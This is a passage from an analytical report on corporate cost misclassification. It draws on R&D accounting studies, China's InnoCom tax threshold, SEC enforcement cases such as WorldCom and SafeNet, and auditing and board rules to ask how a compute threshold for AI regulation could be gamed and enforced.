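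German companies seem to have used capitalization to reach targets. *Capitalizing Research & Development* (Dinh, Kang and Schultze, 2016) examined research-intensive companies that followed international standards. Both the decision to capitalize and the amount were strongly associated with beating a benchmark, such as the previous year's profit or analysts' forecasts. A company whose projects are going well might capitalize more and also beat its forecast honestly, so the association does not prove manipulation. Together with the French result, though, it makes the informative explanation less convincing as a general account.

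The rule can also affect how much research companies do. Oswald, Simpson and Zarowin (2022), in *Capitalization vs. Expensing and the Behavior of R&D Expenditures*, studied the United Kingdom's adoption of international standards in 2005. British companies could previously choose whether to expense or capitalize development spending. Those that had expensed it now had to capitalize it when it met the criteria, and their R&D spending then rose more than that of companies that had capitalized all along. Some managers had probably been holding back research because expensing it reduced profit immediately, an effect that neither manipulation nor signaling describes well.

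### A tax cut for companies above a research threshold

In all three countries, the profit targets came from analysts or from the companies' own past results. In China, a target for research came from the tax authorities, which makes it the closest precedent for a legal threshold on compute. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a program called InnoCom, under which approved high-tech companies pay 15 percent tax on their profits. Since 2008 the ordinary rate has been 25 percent. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on R&D, which economists call its R&D intensity:

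| Annual sales | Minimum R&D intensity |
|---|---|
| Below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million) | 6 percent |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4 percent |
| Above 200 million yuan (about $30 million) | 3 percent |

Because the lower rate applies to the company's whole profit, a small change in reported R&D can make a big difference to its tax bill. A hypothetical company that meets the program's other conditions has sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million. If it reports R&D of 8.7 million, or 2.9 percent of sales, it pays 7.5 million in tax. If it moves another 0.3 million of office costs into R&D, it reaches 3 percent and pays 4.5 million. The relabeling saves it 3 million yuan every year, ten times the amount relabeled.

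Chen and colleagues used tax records from 2008 to 2011, covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Only about 8 percent of the records showed any R&D. Without a threshold, the number of companies should change smoothly as R&D intensity rises. Instead, the researchers found large groups of companies at 3, 4 and 6 percent, a pattern economists call bunching.

Companies bunched at the thresholds the law rewarded. In 2011, small companies bunched only at 6 percent, medium companies only at 4 percent and large companies only at 3 percent. In 2006 and 2007, when there was a single threshold of 5 percent, companies bunched only there. Large foreign-owned companies, which already paid low tax rates before 2008, showed no clear bunching until the reform abolished that advantage, after which they bunched at 3 percent like other large companies.

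To measure the effect, the researchers sorted companies into narrow bands of R&D intensity and fitted a smooth curve to the bands far enough from the threshold to be unaffected by it. They used the curve to estimate how many companies would have been in each band without the program. By this measure, the program raised reported R&D in 2011 by about 25 percent for large companies near the threshold, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones. The 2011 estimate for medium companies was imprecise, but the 2009 estimate was almost the same and much more precise.

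In 2011, about half of the large companies that could have reached the threshold stayed below it, as did about four-fifths of the small ones. InnoCom also required companies to employ enough graduates and research staff, earn 60 percent of their sales from high-tech products, apply in advance and undergo a special audit.

### Separating real research from relabeled costs

Bunching could mean that companies did more research or only that they reported more. Chen and colleagues could separate the two because Chinese accounting standards place R&D among administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment, and the tax records itemize these expenses. Relabeling office salaries as research lowers reported spending on office salaries, which a company that really starts a new research project has no obvious reason to cut at the same time.

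They therefore compared other administrative expenses, as a share of sales, for companies at each level of R&D intensity. These expenses dropped suddenly at the threshold for each size of company, by 0.8 percent of sales for large companies, 1.3 percent for medium companies and 1.4 percent for small ones. The drop for large companies was about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The researchers found no drop when they tested each group at another group's threshold, and no systematic difference among companies further from their own threshold.

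Companies could also have reached the threshold by understating their sales, which would have raised their R&D intensity, but average sales did not fall at the threshold. Companies did not seem to overstate their sales to move into a size class with a lower requirement either, and other categories of cost showed no signs of manipulation. Inventing expenses would have been difficult because the tax authority had records of invoices between companies and their suppliers. It had much less evidence about which heading a real expense belonged under.

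The drop in administrative costs is not conclusive evidence of misclassification, because the companies that chose to join the program differ from those that did not. Some may have cut office spending to pay for research. Others may have underreported their R&D for years and started counting it properly only when they had a financial reason to, in which case the relabeling corrected an earlier error.

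Chen and colleagues then built a model in which each company decides whether to aim for the tax cut and, if so, how much of the gap to close with real research and how much by relabeling. Relabeling has an expected cost, which combines the chance of detection with the penalty. If δ is the share of reported R&D that is really something else, the cost per yuan of reported R&D is:

cost = (e^(ηδ) − 1) / η

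The number η determines how quickly the cost rises as a company relabels a larger share. The researchers simulated 30,000 companies and chose the values that best reproduced the real distribution of R&D intensity, the productivity of companies above and below the threshold, and the drop in administrative costs. They did this only for large companies, which account for more than 80 percent of R&D investment.

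The estimate of η was about 6.8, which means relabeling is cheap at first but quickly becomes expensive. The cost of relabeling a little more is about five times its starting level when the relabeled share reaches 24 percent, and about seventeen times when it reaches 42 percent. On average, 24.2 percent of reported R&D was relabeled spending. The share was 4.3 percent for the company at the tenth percentile and 42.3 percent for the one at the ninetieth. In the model, a company that does not aim for the tax cut has no reason to relabel, so these figures describe only companies that do aim for it, not Chinese industry as a whole.

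Real research also increased, by 16.4 percent for the median company that responded to the program. Companies with few good research projects relabeled more, because reaching the threshold through real research would have cost them more.

The 24.2 percent is close to the drop of about a quarter in the raw data for large companies, but the match is not independent confirmation, because the researchers fitted the model to that drop. If part of the drop had an innocent cause, the true share would be lower. When they assumed that a quarter of the drop came from real changes in spending, the estimated costs of relabeling rose slightly and their other estimates stayed much the same. A different formula for the cost of relabeling also gave a similar share. Relabeling was probably common and substantial, but its share is not known to a tenth of a percent.

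### Larger rewards and closer audits

Chen and colleagues also used the model to vary the size of the tax cut. With a threshold of 6 percent, lowering the special tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabeled share by almost ten percentage points. A larger tax cut also increased real research, but it attracted companies with worse projects, which had more to gain from relabeling.

"Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China" compares InnoCom with an American-style tax credit, which pays companies a percentage of their additional R&D and, unlike InnoCom, has no threshold. If relabeling were as costly to companies under the credit as under InnoCom, the tax lost relative to real R&D gained would be about 0.15 for the credit and 2.5 for InnoCom. But tax officials would have to check every company that claimed the credit, so each would face less scrutiny. If relabeling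 made up 24 percent of reported R&D under the credit, as it did under InnoCom, the credit's figure would rise to 4.13. The two policies' figures would be equal if that share were about 14 percent.

A threshold gives companies near it a strong reason to relabel, but it can also leave inspectors with fewer companies to examine. This advantage depends on how thinly inspectors would otherwise spread their work, so it does not show that thresholds are better in general. The argument applies fairly naturally to compute, since only a few developers train models large enough to approach a legal threshold.

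Chinese companies wanted to be above their threshold, but an AI developer would usually want to be below its own, so suspicious bunching in compute would appear just under the threshold. Detecting it would require far more models than exist near 10²⁵ FLOP. The method that separated real from relabeled R&D does not need a large population in principle, but it requires data on the category that expenses were moved out of. Chinese tax officials received figures for both R&D and other administrative expenses, whereas a compute regulator might receive only the training figure.

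### When every dollar counts

The US research tax credit has no research threshold, so companies have a reason to relabel costs as research at any level of spending. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes a regular credit of 20 percent and an alternative of 14 percent. The regular credit applies to qualifying research spending above a base amount, so a company that finds another $1 million of qualifying costs above its base can claim up to $200,000.

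*Limits of tax regulation* (Laplante, Skaife and colleagues, 2019) studied how companies use the ambiguity of tax reporting to classify indirect costs as R&D. An indirect cost supports several activities, like the rent of a building that contains both a laboratory and a sales office. An increase of one standard deviation in such classification was associated with a 1.7 percent reduction in the effective tax rate, which is tax as a share of profit before tax, or a 1.5 percent reduction when counting only tax paid in cash.

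Companies that classified more costs this way also recorded larger liabilities for uncertain tax benefits. American accounting rules require these liabilities when tax inspectors might reject a benefit the company has claimed, so the companies or their auditors seem to have doubted some of the claims. This evidence is useful because it comes from inside the companies, although a doubtful claim may still be legal. Tax officials seem to have doubts too. *Research Credit Audits* (Roberson, Donatello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service has been examining credit claims more closely in recent years.

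### Companies that report no research at all

Some companies that leave R&D out of their accounts still receive patents, though an investor might take the blank to mean that they do no research. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, checked the blanks against patent records, which do not depend on a company's accounting choices. They found that 10.5 percent of companies with a blank had filed and received patents, 14 times the rate for companies that explicitly reported zero R&D. Apart from the most active 5 to 10 percent, companies that reported R&D had similar patent filings to companies that had patents but left R&D blank.

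Patents alone do not show that a company misclassified anything. Its research might be too small to report separately, or its patents might come from work done years earlier. Changes of auditor provide stronger evidence. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors. Koh and Reeb studied companies that had patents but left R&D blank in their accounts, and compared the change in reporting after a forced switch of auditor with the change at other companies. Those with a new auditor became more likely to report R&D.

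The collapse of an auditor gives a client no reason to start doing research. The more likely explanation is that clients were already recording research spending under another heading, and that the old auditor had accepted a blank R&D line while the new one did not. The result shows that the label depended partly on who was checking, but not how much R&D companies had left out or whether they had done so on purpose.

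Koh, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *Deleting unreported innovation*, tested six ways researchers can handle companies that report no R&D or patents. Leaving these companies out of a study can bias its results, and so can treating them as non-innovators and marking them with an extra variable. A regulator would make the same mistake if it read an empty line in a developer's compute report as zero.

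### Definitions and lists

In each case, a reward influenced how companies labeled their spending. German companies capitalized more research and development when it helped them reach a profit benchmark, Chinese companies reported more research at the exact percentage that brought a tax cut, and American companies classified more of their indirect costs as research when a tax credit rewarded it. Managers could do this without false invoices because real spending could plausibly go under more than one heading.

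None of the studies compares a rule that relies on a definition with one that adds a list of examples, so the case for lists depends on how they apply to particular costs. A manager could argue that redesigning a running shoe for next season fits the general definition of development because it applies new knowledge to a substantially improved product. The argument fails under ASC 730, which lists seasonal design changes among the activities that normally do not count. An auditor can cite that item without judging how new the knowledge was.

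Lists help less when their entries are vague. InnoCom originally required companies to work in one of several industries that the state wanted to encourage, but Chen and colleagues found the industries so broadly defined that the requirement was not a substantial obstacle. Companies could also easily influence which of their products counted as high-tech. A list of activities also does not settle how to divide a shared cost. The IASB excludes general overheads from the cost of a capitalized asset unless the company can attribute them directly to preparing the asset for use, and that exception leaves much of the decision to the company.

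Lists also become outdated, as the American software rule did. Its three stages gave clear answers when programmers worked through them in order, and much poorer ones once they stopped. AI development changes faster, so a list of what counts as training compute would need regular revision. Such a list could still settle some of the gray areas that Casper and colleagues identified, and do so before any developer knew which answer would keep its model below the threshold.

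## Enforcement cases and how the misclassified costs were found

The American regressions and the Chinese tax records point to misclassification across groups of companies. Enforcement cases show it inside a single company, because investigators can read the emails, contracts and ledger entries behind a charge. These records often reveal how managers moved a cost, and sometimes why. The cases can't show how common the practice is, because they include only companies that were caught. In a study of its own work, the SEC counted 515 enforcement actions over financial reporting, against 164 entities and 705 individuals. McVay's sample alone had almost 24,000 company-years with a special item that reduced profit, and investigators can have examined only a few of them.

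Most of the companies below settled without admitting or denying the SEC's account, so the details are largely the regulator's version.

### Borden's restructuring charge

In 1992 the food company Borden recorded a restructuring charge of $642 million. After communications with the SEC, it cut the charge to $377.2 million. Of the $264.8 million it removed, it moved $145.5 million, including marketing, environmental and legal costs, into operating expenses for the same year. Including those costs in the restructuring charge had made Borden's ordinary business look $145.5 million more profitable without changing the 1992 net loss, so it was classification shifting in the strict sense.

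The other $119.3 million should not have been recorded in 1992. It consisted of $59.8 million for integration, marketing and computer systems, which Borden recorded as 1993 expenses, and $59.5 million for programs it had canceled. Removing both from 1992 reduced that year's net loss by $75.2 million after tax and increased the 1993 loss by $37.1 million. McVay suspected that companies also put some of the next year's costs into the current year's special item, as Borden did.

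McVay's figure of $192 million for marketing is hard to match to this correction. Borden gave no separate total for marketing, and neither part of the correction is that large, so if the figure is right, it must include amounts from both parts.

The charge was roughly a tenth of Borden's annual sales, so a regulator had an obvious reason to ask about it. The rules on what such a charge could include remained unsettled for years. The SEC's *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing Restructuring and Asset Impairment Charges* (1999) announced new staff guidance seven years after Borden took its charge.

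### WorldCom's telephone bills

The telephone company WorldCom recorded running costs as assets, which raised its net income. This was wrongful capitalization, not classification shifting, but it is the best-known example of an insider tracing misplaced costs.

Line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other carriers to use their networks, made up about half of its expenses, according to Channel Futures' *WorldCom Execs Concealed Glut, Investigators Say*. When these costs began to rise faster than revenue, managers drew down reserves, which are amounts a company has already charged against profit to cover expected bills. According to an investigation reported by The Register (2002), a technology news site, regulators then blocked a merger with Sprint, a rival whose reserves would have topped up WorldCom's, and WorldCom soon began moving line costs into its capital accounts. In a July 2000 email,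 an employee had suggested capitalizing the cost of unused network capacity.

In May 2002 Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, began examining the company's capital spending. According to a statement WorldCom gave the SEC, she found that questionable transfers into the capital accounts during 2001 and early 2002 consisted of line costs, which the company had previously treated as expenses. She raised the transfers with the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, and the controller, David Myers. Around June 12 she and a colleague, Glyn Smith, took the matter to Max Bobbitt, the chairman of the board's audit committee. Bobbitt asked the outside auditor, KPMG, to investigate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*.

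Cooper found the costs by examining the asset accounts that had received them. In the expense accounts, a fall in line costs could look like good management. The misclassification was easier to detect in an asset account, because each entry there should correspond to something the company owns, and a fee for using another company's network usually does not.

Others could have noticed the misclassified costs earlier. The previous auditor, Arthur Andersen, had attested that WorldCom's processes for line costs and for capitalizing assets were effective, according to a teaching case from the University of New Mexico. Some employees knew about the misclassification and kept quiet. *Reports*, a Light Reading article on the later investigations, attributes their silence partly to fear of losing their jobs.

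WorldCom restated $3.8 billion in June 2002 and another $3.8 billion soon afterward. It filed for bankruptcy in July and admitted in August that it had also misused its reserves. Criminal indictments followed later that month. The SEC eventually estimated that WorldCom had overstated its income by about $9 billion, according to BTW Media. Internal audit had therefore exposed only part of the fraud, and much of the rest emerged as the company collapsed.

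### SafeNet's advertising

SafeNet made information security software and often bought other companies. It published non-GAAP earnings that left out the cost of integrating them. According to the SEC, the chief financial officer, Kenneth Mueller, realized near the end of 2004 that SafeNet would miss its earnings target for the quarter. He had accountants move all of its American advertising costs, including some from earlier quarters, into integration costs. This raised non-GAAP earnings by about six cents per share.

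SafeNet was still short of the target, so the accountants also classified all of its foreign advertising and half of its foreign subsidiaries' travel, meals and entertainment as integration costs. These came to about $1.1 million, or another three cents per share. SafeNet had now classified about 104 percent of the quarter's advertising costs as integration.

SafeNet treated the cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts, more plausibly. It assigned 66 percent of that cost to integration because an acquisition had made the company 66 percent larger. SafeNet presented this ratio to its auditor and audit committee as a method, but nobody had checked which costs the acquisition had caused. A developer that uses a fixed percentage to divide shared compute between training and research could have the same problem.

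The emails also show intent, which a regression cannot do. After the auditor found an unrecorded invoice for about $301,000, an assistant controller told her superiors that she "had to put $100k into integration to keep the EPS" (earnings per share).

An analyst on a conference call asked why the integration costs included marketing, and the chief executive, Anthony Caputo, replied that the costs were one-time and related to rebranding an acquired company. In March 2005 the audit partner told the audit committee that the costs "should not be recurring and are subject to challenge". The committee asked management for an explanation and received a misleading memo that the accounting department had drafted with input from Caputo and Mueller.

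In the second quarter of 2005, SafeNet planned to report about $5 million of integration costs. The auditor called its use of the category "abusive" and insisted that about $3 million were ordinary expenses. SafeNet took about $2.6 million out of the integration line in its income statement but still excluded that amount from its non-GAAP profit, which kept the figure analysts were watching at the level management wanted. To explain the difference, it added three "non-recurring" headings to its reconciliation, for research, sales and administration. Nearly half of the $2.6 million was the salaries of about sixty employees whom SafeNet supposedly planned to dismiss, though it never dismissed some of them.

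SafeNet's wider trouble began with a different offense, in which executives backdated stock options to days when the share price was low. According to a news article republished by the investment firm Vector Capital, the backdating led to an internal investigation, a restatement and the threat of removal from the Nasdaq stock exchange. The SEC brought its case in 2009, more than four years after the advertising entries.

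The settlements in the SEC's *SafeNet, Inc., et. al* (2009) cover both offenses. SafeNet agreed to pay $1 million, Caputo $250,000 and Mueller $75,000, and Mueller accepted a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Two of the three accountants agreed to penalties of $25,000 and $15,000. The case was the SEC's first under Regulation G, its rule on non-GAAP figures.

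### DXC's integration costs

DXC Technology, an information technology company formed by a merger in April 2017, excluded what it called transaction, separation and integration costs from its non-GAAP profit. It told investors that these were planning, financing and advisory fees for the merger and other acquisitions, along with the cost of separating one of its businesses. The SEC's *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023) lists other costs that DXC included in this category, such as ordinary staff costs, part of its audit fees, the cost of adopting a new accounting standard for leases and part of a settlement with a dismissed executive. In three quarters between July 2018 and June 2019, DXC overstated its non-GAAP profit by at least $29 million, $30 million and $24 million, about 5 percent each time.

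Business units proposed costs for the category, and a financial planning group approved them, often without recording why. The units had a reason to propose them, because an approved cost no longer counted against their internal profit, but the SEC did not describe a plan like Mueller's. Some planners thought the controller's office was responsible for checking the costs, while the controller's staff thought the planners had already checked them. After each quarter, the controller's staff received a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of lines and no adequate descriptions, and had little time to review it. A regulator would be no better able to check a list of computing jobs marked only "research".

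An assistant controller raised the problem quarter after quarter. In one email, the assistant controller questioned $19 million of internal labor and noted that the office had requested a breakdown by project. The office never received the breakdown, but DXC published its results anyway, and the assistant controller signed an internal certification with a note about the missing documents.

Even when the planners answered, their answers could mislead. Over six quarters, DXC excluded more than $38 million for closing a data center and moving its work to another one nearby. The planners correctly said that DXC was combining two facilities after the merger. But before the merger, the landlord had already refused to renew the lease, so the company would have had to move anyway. The planners also described a consultant's work as standardizing tax methods for the merged company, when the contract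 was for finding additional tax credits to claim. Both explanations sounded reasonable, and only outside evidence, the landlord's notice in one case and the contract in the other, showed that the label was wrong.

DXC agreed to pay $8 million and to adopt a written policy and proper controls. The SEC accused it of negligence, which does not require proof that anyone meant to mislead investors.

### ADM's Nutrition division

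Archer-Daniels-Midland (ADM), a large agricultural company, moved profit between its divisions, which left its total profit unchanged. It told investors that Nutrition, its smallest division, would increase operating profit by 15 to 20 percent a year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), managers made up shortfalls by having the other two divisions give Nutrition rebates and better prices, some of them on sales already made. These adjustments were worth $4.7 million in 2019, $20.7 million in 2021 and $9.1 million in 2022. The 2021 adjustment raised Nutrition's growth from 17 percent to its target of 20 percent.

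Divisions normally resist giving away their profit, which limits this kind of transfer. ADM had weakened that check by linking bonuses throughout the company to Nutrition's growth. After the 2019 transfer, senior staff in the division that had given up the profit exchanged messages about Nutrition owing them golf and a steak dinner.

In January 2024 ADM announced an internal investigation into accounting in its Nutrition segment, and its shares fell 24 percent on the next trading day. It later concluded that the adjustments were improper and corrected its accounts. NYU Law's database of enforcement cases records a $40 million penalty and lists self-reporting and cooperation among the steps ADM took. According to Fortune (2026), former chief financial officer Ray Young agreed to pay about $651,000, and Vince Macciocchi, who had run Nutrition, agreed to pay about $529,000. Vikram Luthar, who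 succeeded Young, was still contesting fraud charges in January 2026.

### Who noticed, and what happened next

| Company | Who questioned the label | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Borden | The SEC, about a published charge | Borden restated its accounts |
| WorldCom | The head of internal audit | She went to the audit committee, which brought in KPMG |
| SafeNet | An analyst, then the outside auditor | SafeNet gave misleading answers, then renamed the costs |
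| DXC | An assistant controller | DXC published its results without the documents |
| ADM | An internal investigation | ADM corrected its accounts |

No outsider exposed any of these companies from published accounts alone. The analyst in the SafeNet case asked the right question but could not test the answer. In the Borden case, the SEC also started from a published figure, but it could press the company for an explanation.

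At WorldCom and DXC, employees questioned the costs well before any regulator acted. Cooper succeeded at WorldCom because she could examine the accounts herself and take her findings past the managers responsible. DXC's assistant controller depended on the people who had approved the costs to provide the evidence against them. SafeNet's assistant controller at first refused to make another improper entry, but gave in when a superior promised it would be the last. These cases probably make insiders look more effective than they are, because employees whose objections fail may never appear in a regulator's files.

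Correction was also slow. DXC's 2018 figures led to a penalty in 2023, and ADM did not correct its 2019 figures until 2024. A compute threshold is supposed to impose duties while a model is in use, but after a five-year delay the developer would probably have replaced the model.

### What a written definition changed

DXC's controller's office recognized that it needed a policy on non-GAAP figures and circulated numerous drafts, including to the outside auditor. DXC adopted none of them, so employees had to decide for themselves what counted as an integration cost. Although DXC had no such policy, the SEC held it to the plain meaning of its published description of the category.

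ADM, by contrast, had a written policy that its divisions must trade with one another as they would with a third party, and it told investors in its accounts that sales between divisions took place at roughly market prices. The policy did not stop the transfers, but investigators could test each one against it. The original contracts contained no such rebates, and ADM had no evidence that an outside customer would have received them.

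An even more specific rule applied to Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Monsanto Company* (2016), a company may record a payment to a customer as an expense only up to the fair value of a service the customer provides in return, and must subtract the rest from revenue. The SEC said Monsanto recorded more than $56 million of rebates in Canada, France and Germany as selling and administrative expenses. This made Roundup's gross profit (sales minus cost of goods sold) look higher but did not change core earnings. The rule did not prevent the error, but it left little room to argue about where the rebates belonged.

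A definition would not have stopped Mueller either, since he had set out to reach a particular number. Definitions seem to be more useful to employees who want to classify a cost correctly and to investigators who must later show that someone did not, and the same is probably true for compute. The itemized report that Casper and colleagues propose would commit a developer to a description, as DXC's published wording did.

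## What auditors and boards do about misclassified costs

SafeNet's auditor noticed the misclassified costs within months, but those costs still stayed out of the profit figure that analysts were watching. An auditor gives an opinion on the accounts, which do not include non-GAAP figures. Even within the accounts, the auditor does not have to remove every wrong label, because the opinion covers only material misstatements, those large or important enough to affect users' decisions.

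### When a wrong label is material

ISA 450 is the international auditing standard on misstatements, used in many countries. Its British edition, the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), defines misstatements to include wrong classifications as well as wrong amounts. Moving $20 million of overheads into a restructuring charge is therefore a misstatement, even though net income is correct.

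The auditor must record every misstatement found, unless it is clearly trivial, and ask managers to correct it. If managers refuse, the auditor must find out why, decide whether the uncorrected misstatements are material, and report them to the board. The auditor also asks managers to state in writing whether they believe these misstatements are immaterial.

Auditors usually start with an amount when deciding what is material, often about 5 percent of profit before tax. For the invented company with core earnings of $150 million, that would be about $5 million if nearly all of its $30 million of interest and tax is tax.

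Under ISA 450, auditors may judge a misclassification immaterial even if it exceeds "the materiality level or levels applied in evaluating other misstatements". They must consider its effect on loan terms, individual lines, subtotals and key ratios. The standard's example is a small error between two balance sheet lines that does not affect the income statement or any key ratio. Classification shifting changes an income statement subtotal, so the example gives little support for treating it as immaterial, but auditors may also use the permission in other cases.

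Small misstatements can also be material because of their circumstances. Auditors should consider whether an error hides a change in earnings, helps managers earn a bonus, affects compliance with regulations, or matters in light of an earnings forecast that the company has given. Here is how the rules might apply to the invented company:

| Misclassification | Compared with $5 million | Likely judgment |
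|---|---|---|
| $8 million between two large balance sheet lines, with no effect on key ratios | Above | Probably immaterial |
| $20 million of overheads in a special item, which turns a missed forecast into a beaten one | Above | Material |
| $3 million of overheads in a special item, when core earnings were $2 million short of the forecast | Below | Possibly material |

Managers cannot defend a classification shift merely by showing that it leaves profit unchanged. Under ISA 450, if a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are materially misstated even if it overstates expenses by the same amount. This would apply to an internet company that wrongly reported the full price of airline tickets as revenue.

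American rules are more explicit about misclassified costs. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's auditing standard on evaluating results lists misclassification between recurring and non-recurring income among the factors that can make an error material. In 1999 the SEC's staff issued Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (SAB 99) because companies and auditors were treating errors below 5 percent as automatically immaterial. The staff rejected relying exclusively on any percentage threshold. They said a small misstatement could be material if, for example, it hid a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, as the $3 million in the table would. They also warned companies not to assume that small deliberate misstatements made to manage earnings are immaterial.

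SAB 99 and ISA 450 both allow a small error to be material, so they are less opposed than they first appear. But neither makes any single circumstance decisive, so an auditor who wants to avoid a dispute with a client can acknowledge that a shifted cost affected a subtotal and still conclude that the error was immaterial.

### Which attempts auditors let pass

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms, who described 515 cases from their own work in which they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings. The researchers could then compare the features of each attempt with the auditor's decision on whether to require a correction.

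In a survey, auditors were more likely to require an adjustment when an attempt to manage earnings raised the current year's income, when the amount was material and when the client was small. Shifting a cost between lines does not raise net income, so it lacks the first of these features. *Earnings Management Constraints* (Abernathy, Beyer and Rapley, 2014) cites the survey as a reason to expect that auditors examine classification less closely. It adds that audits generally concentrate on the balance sheet, not the income statement.

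Auditors were also less likely to object if managers had arranged a transaction to satisfy the exact wording of a precise rule, or had relied on their own judgment in applying an imprecise one. Restructuring charges left managers plenty of room for judgment.

The auditors surveyed all worked for one firm, relied on memory, and could describe only attempts they had noticed. If auditors look less carefully at shifts that leave net income unchanged, the survey would miss many of them. It is better evidence of how auditors responded to what they found than of how much they found.

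### Companies that have fewer other methods

Auditors, analysts and investors also watch for the other two methods of earnings management, moving profit between years and cutting real spending. Closer control of those methods could push managers toward classification shifting. Abernathy and colleagues tested this on 33,619 company-years from 1988 to 2011, excluding financial companies and utilities.

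They marked a company as a likely shifter if its core earnings were higher than a version of McVay's model predicted and the earnings per share used by analysts, which usually leave out special items, were higher than the official figure. About 21 percent of the sample met both conditions. They then estimated how the odds of being a likely shifter changed with each obstacle to the other methods.

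Companies that had probably used up much of their room to move profit between years were more likely to shift. The researchers identified them by their net operating assets, which grow when a company keeps recording profit before the cash arrives. Companies with high net operating assets for their industry had about 21 percent higher odds of being likely shifters, which would raise an average company's probability from 21 to about 24 percent.

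The odds of classification shifting were about 19 percent higher at companies for which analysts forecast cash flow as well as earnings. The difference between the two forecasts is a forecast of accruals, so an unusual accrual is easier to notice. Shifting was also more likely at companies with weak finances, a small market share or more shares held by large institutions, all of which make spending cuts harder or more costly.

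Companies audited by one of the largest firms were no more or less likely to misclassify costs than others, and misclassification was not clearly more or less common after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than before it. Companies that kept the same auditor for more than eight years had about 7 percent lower odds of misclassifying costs. But among the 7,638 company-years in which earnings only just reached a benchmark, where misclassification is most likely to matter, the effect of keeping an auditor that long was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

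Tighter control does not always push managers toward classification shifting. One possible reason, and the one Abernathy and colleagues give for their results, is that a good auditor makes it harder both to shift classifications and to move profit between years. They also cite earlier research in which managers moved profit between years less after Sarbanes-Oxley but cut or distorted real spending more. A rule can therefore push managers toward another kind of earnings management even if they shift no costs into special items.

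Classification shifting is also a convenient last resort because managers can do it later than the other two methods. They have to change spending during the year, but they can adjust accruals after year-end until the company closes its books, and they can move costs between lines until it announces its earnings. Consistent with this order, companies with unexpectedly large accruals or unexpected changes in real spending were less likely to shift costs.

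The result for accruals may be partly mechanical. A large write-down lowers accruals and also pushes official earnings below the earnings that analysts use, so a company that writes down a factory is more likely to be marked as a shifter even if it moved no costs. The test can also mark a company whose business did better than predicted. Fan and colleagues' evidence that companies shift more when they have little room left for accruals supports the general conclusion, but the 21 percent figure doesn't measure the share of companies that misclassify costs.

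### New rules for boards

Many companies made their boards more independent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals because stock exchange rules required it. American exchanges proposed the rules in 2002, and the rules took effect in 2004. Most of a company's directors had to be independent of it, and the committees overseeing its accounts and its executives' pay had to consist entirely of independent directors.

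Joo and Chamberlain (2016), in *The Effects of Governance on Classification Shifting and Compensation Shielding*, used this change as a natural experiment. They compared companies that had to change their boards with companies that already met the new rules, in 2000–2001 and 2003–2006. If independent directors prevent it, classification shifting should have fallen more at the companies forced to change. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the economy.

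The researchers measured shifting as McVay did, by the unexpected core earnings that went with each dollar of special items, and repeated the test with Fan and colleagues' prediction. A negative figure below means that shifting fell more at companies forced to change:

| What the company had to change | Company-years in the test | Extra change per dollar, McVay's model | Extra change per dollar, Fan and colleagues' model |
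|---|---|---|---|
| Pay committee | 2,302 | −23 cents | +8 cents |
| Audit committee | 2,218 | +12 cents | +31 cents |
| Whole board | 3,208 | +5 cents | +10 cents |

None of the six figures differs clearly from zero, and five have the wrong sign. But the test was too imprecise to show that independence made no difference. The 23-cent fall has a standard error of about 26 cents, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large reduction to a substantial increase.

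Shifting seemed to fall after 2002 at companies in general, but the decline was statistically clear only with Fan and colleagues' model. A new accounting standard that took effect around that time required companies to record restructuring costs when they incurred them, instead of when they committed to a plan, so the decline may have had little to do with boards.

Joo and Chamberlain found more encouraging results when they compared companies from 1995 to 2012. They combined nine features of boards and ownership, such as the share of independent directors and the chief executive's stake, into one index. Companies one point higher on the index (about one standard deviation) had roughly 9 cents less unexpected core earnings per dollar of special items, with either prediction model. However, companies that choose stronger boards may differ in their willingness to misclassify costs, a problem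 the natural experiment was meant to avoid.

Changes of auditor were associated with larger differences. When a company moved to one of the four largest accounting firms, the figure was 35 to 37 cents lower per dollar. When it moved to a smaller firm, the figure was 51 to 81 cents higher, though only 122 of the 785 changes were to smaller firms. Joo and Chamberlain call the first group improvements in audit quality, but they accept that this is debatable, since most were moves from one of the four largest firms to another. The result may have more to do with a new auditor re-examining old classifications than with the new firm's size, which would fit Koh and Reeb's evidence from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. Some companies also change auditors to find one who will object less.

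### Taking away the reward

Boards can also make shifting less profitable for executives without detecting specific misplaced costs. Some pay plans explicitly exclude certain charges. General Electric's 2007 plan excluded the effect of restructuring charges and other unusual items. Washington Mutual, a bank that failed in 2008, left most of its provisions for bad loans out of the operating profit it used for that year's bonuses.

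Joo and Chamberlain tested whether independent pay committees rewarded executives less for shifting costs. If a company reported special items, they treated any core earnings above the predicted level as possible shifted costs. Before the reform, companies without an independent pay committee paid their chief executives more when this amount was larger. The link weakened after 2002, most of all at companies that the reform forced to change their pay committees.

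The estimated effect is large enough to matter to an executive. If costs that may have been shifted rose by one standard deviation, or 5.4 percent of sales, the new committee cut incentive pay by about $138,000, or by about $231,000 including the general change after 2002. The median chief executive in the wider sample received about $1.5 million in incentive pay. The evidence is weaker for companies that had to change their audit committee, and companies that had to change the whole board showed no clear extra effect.

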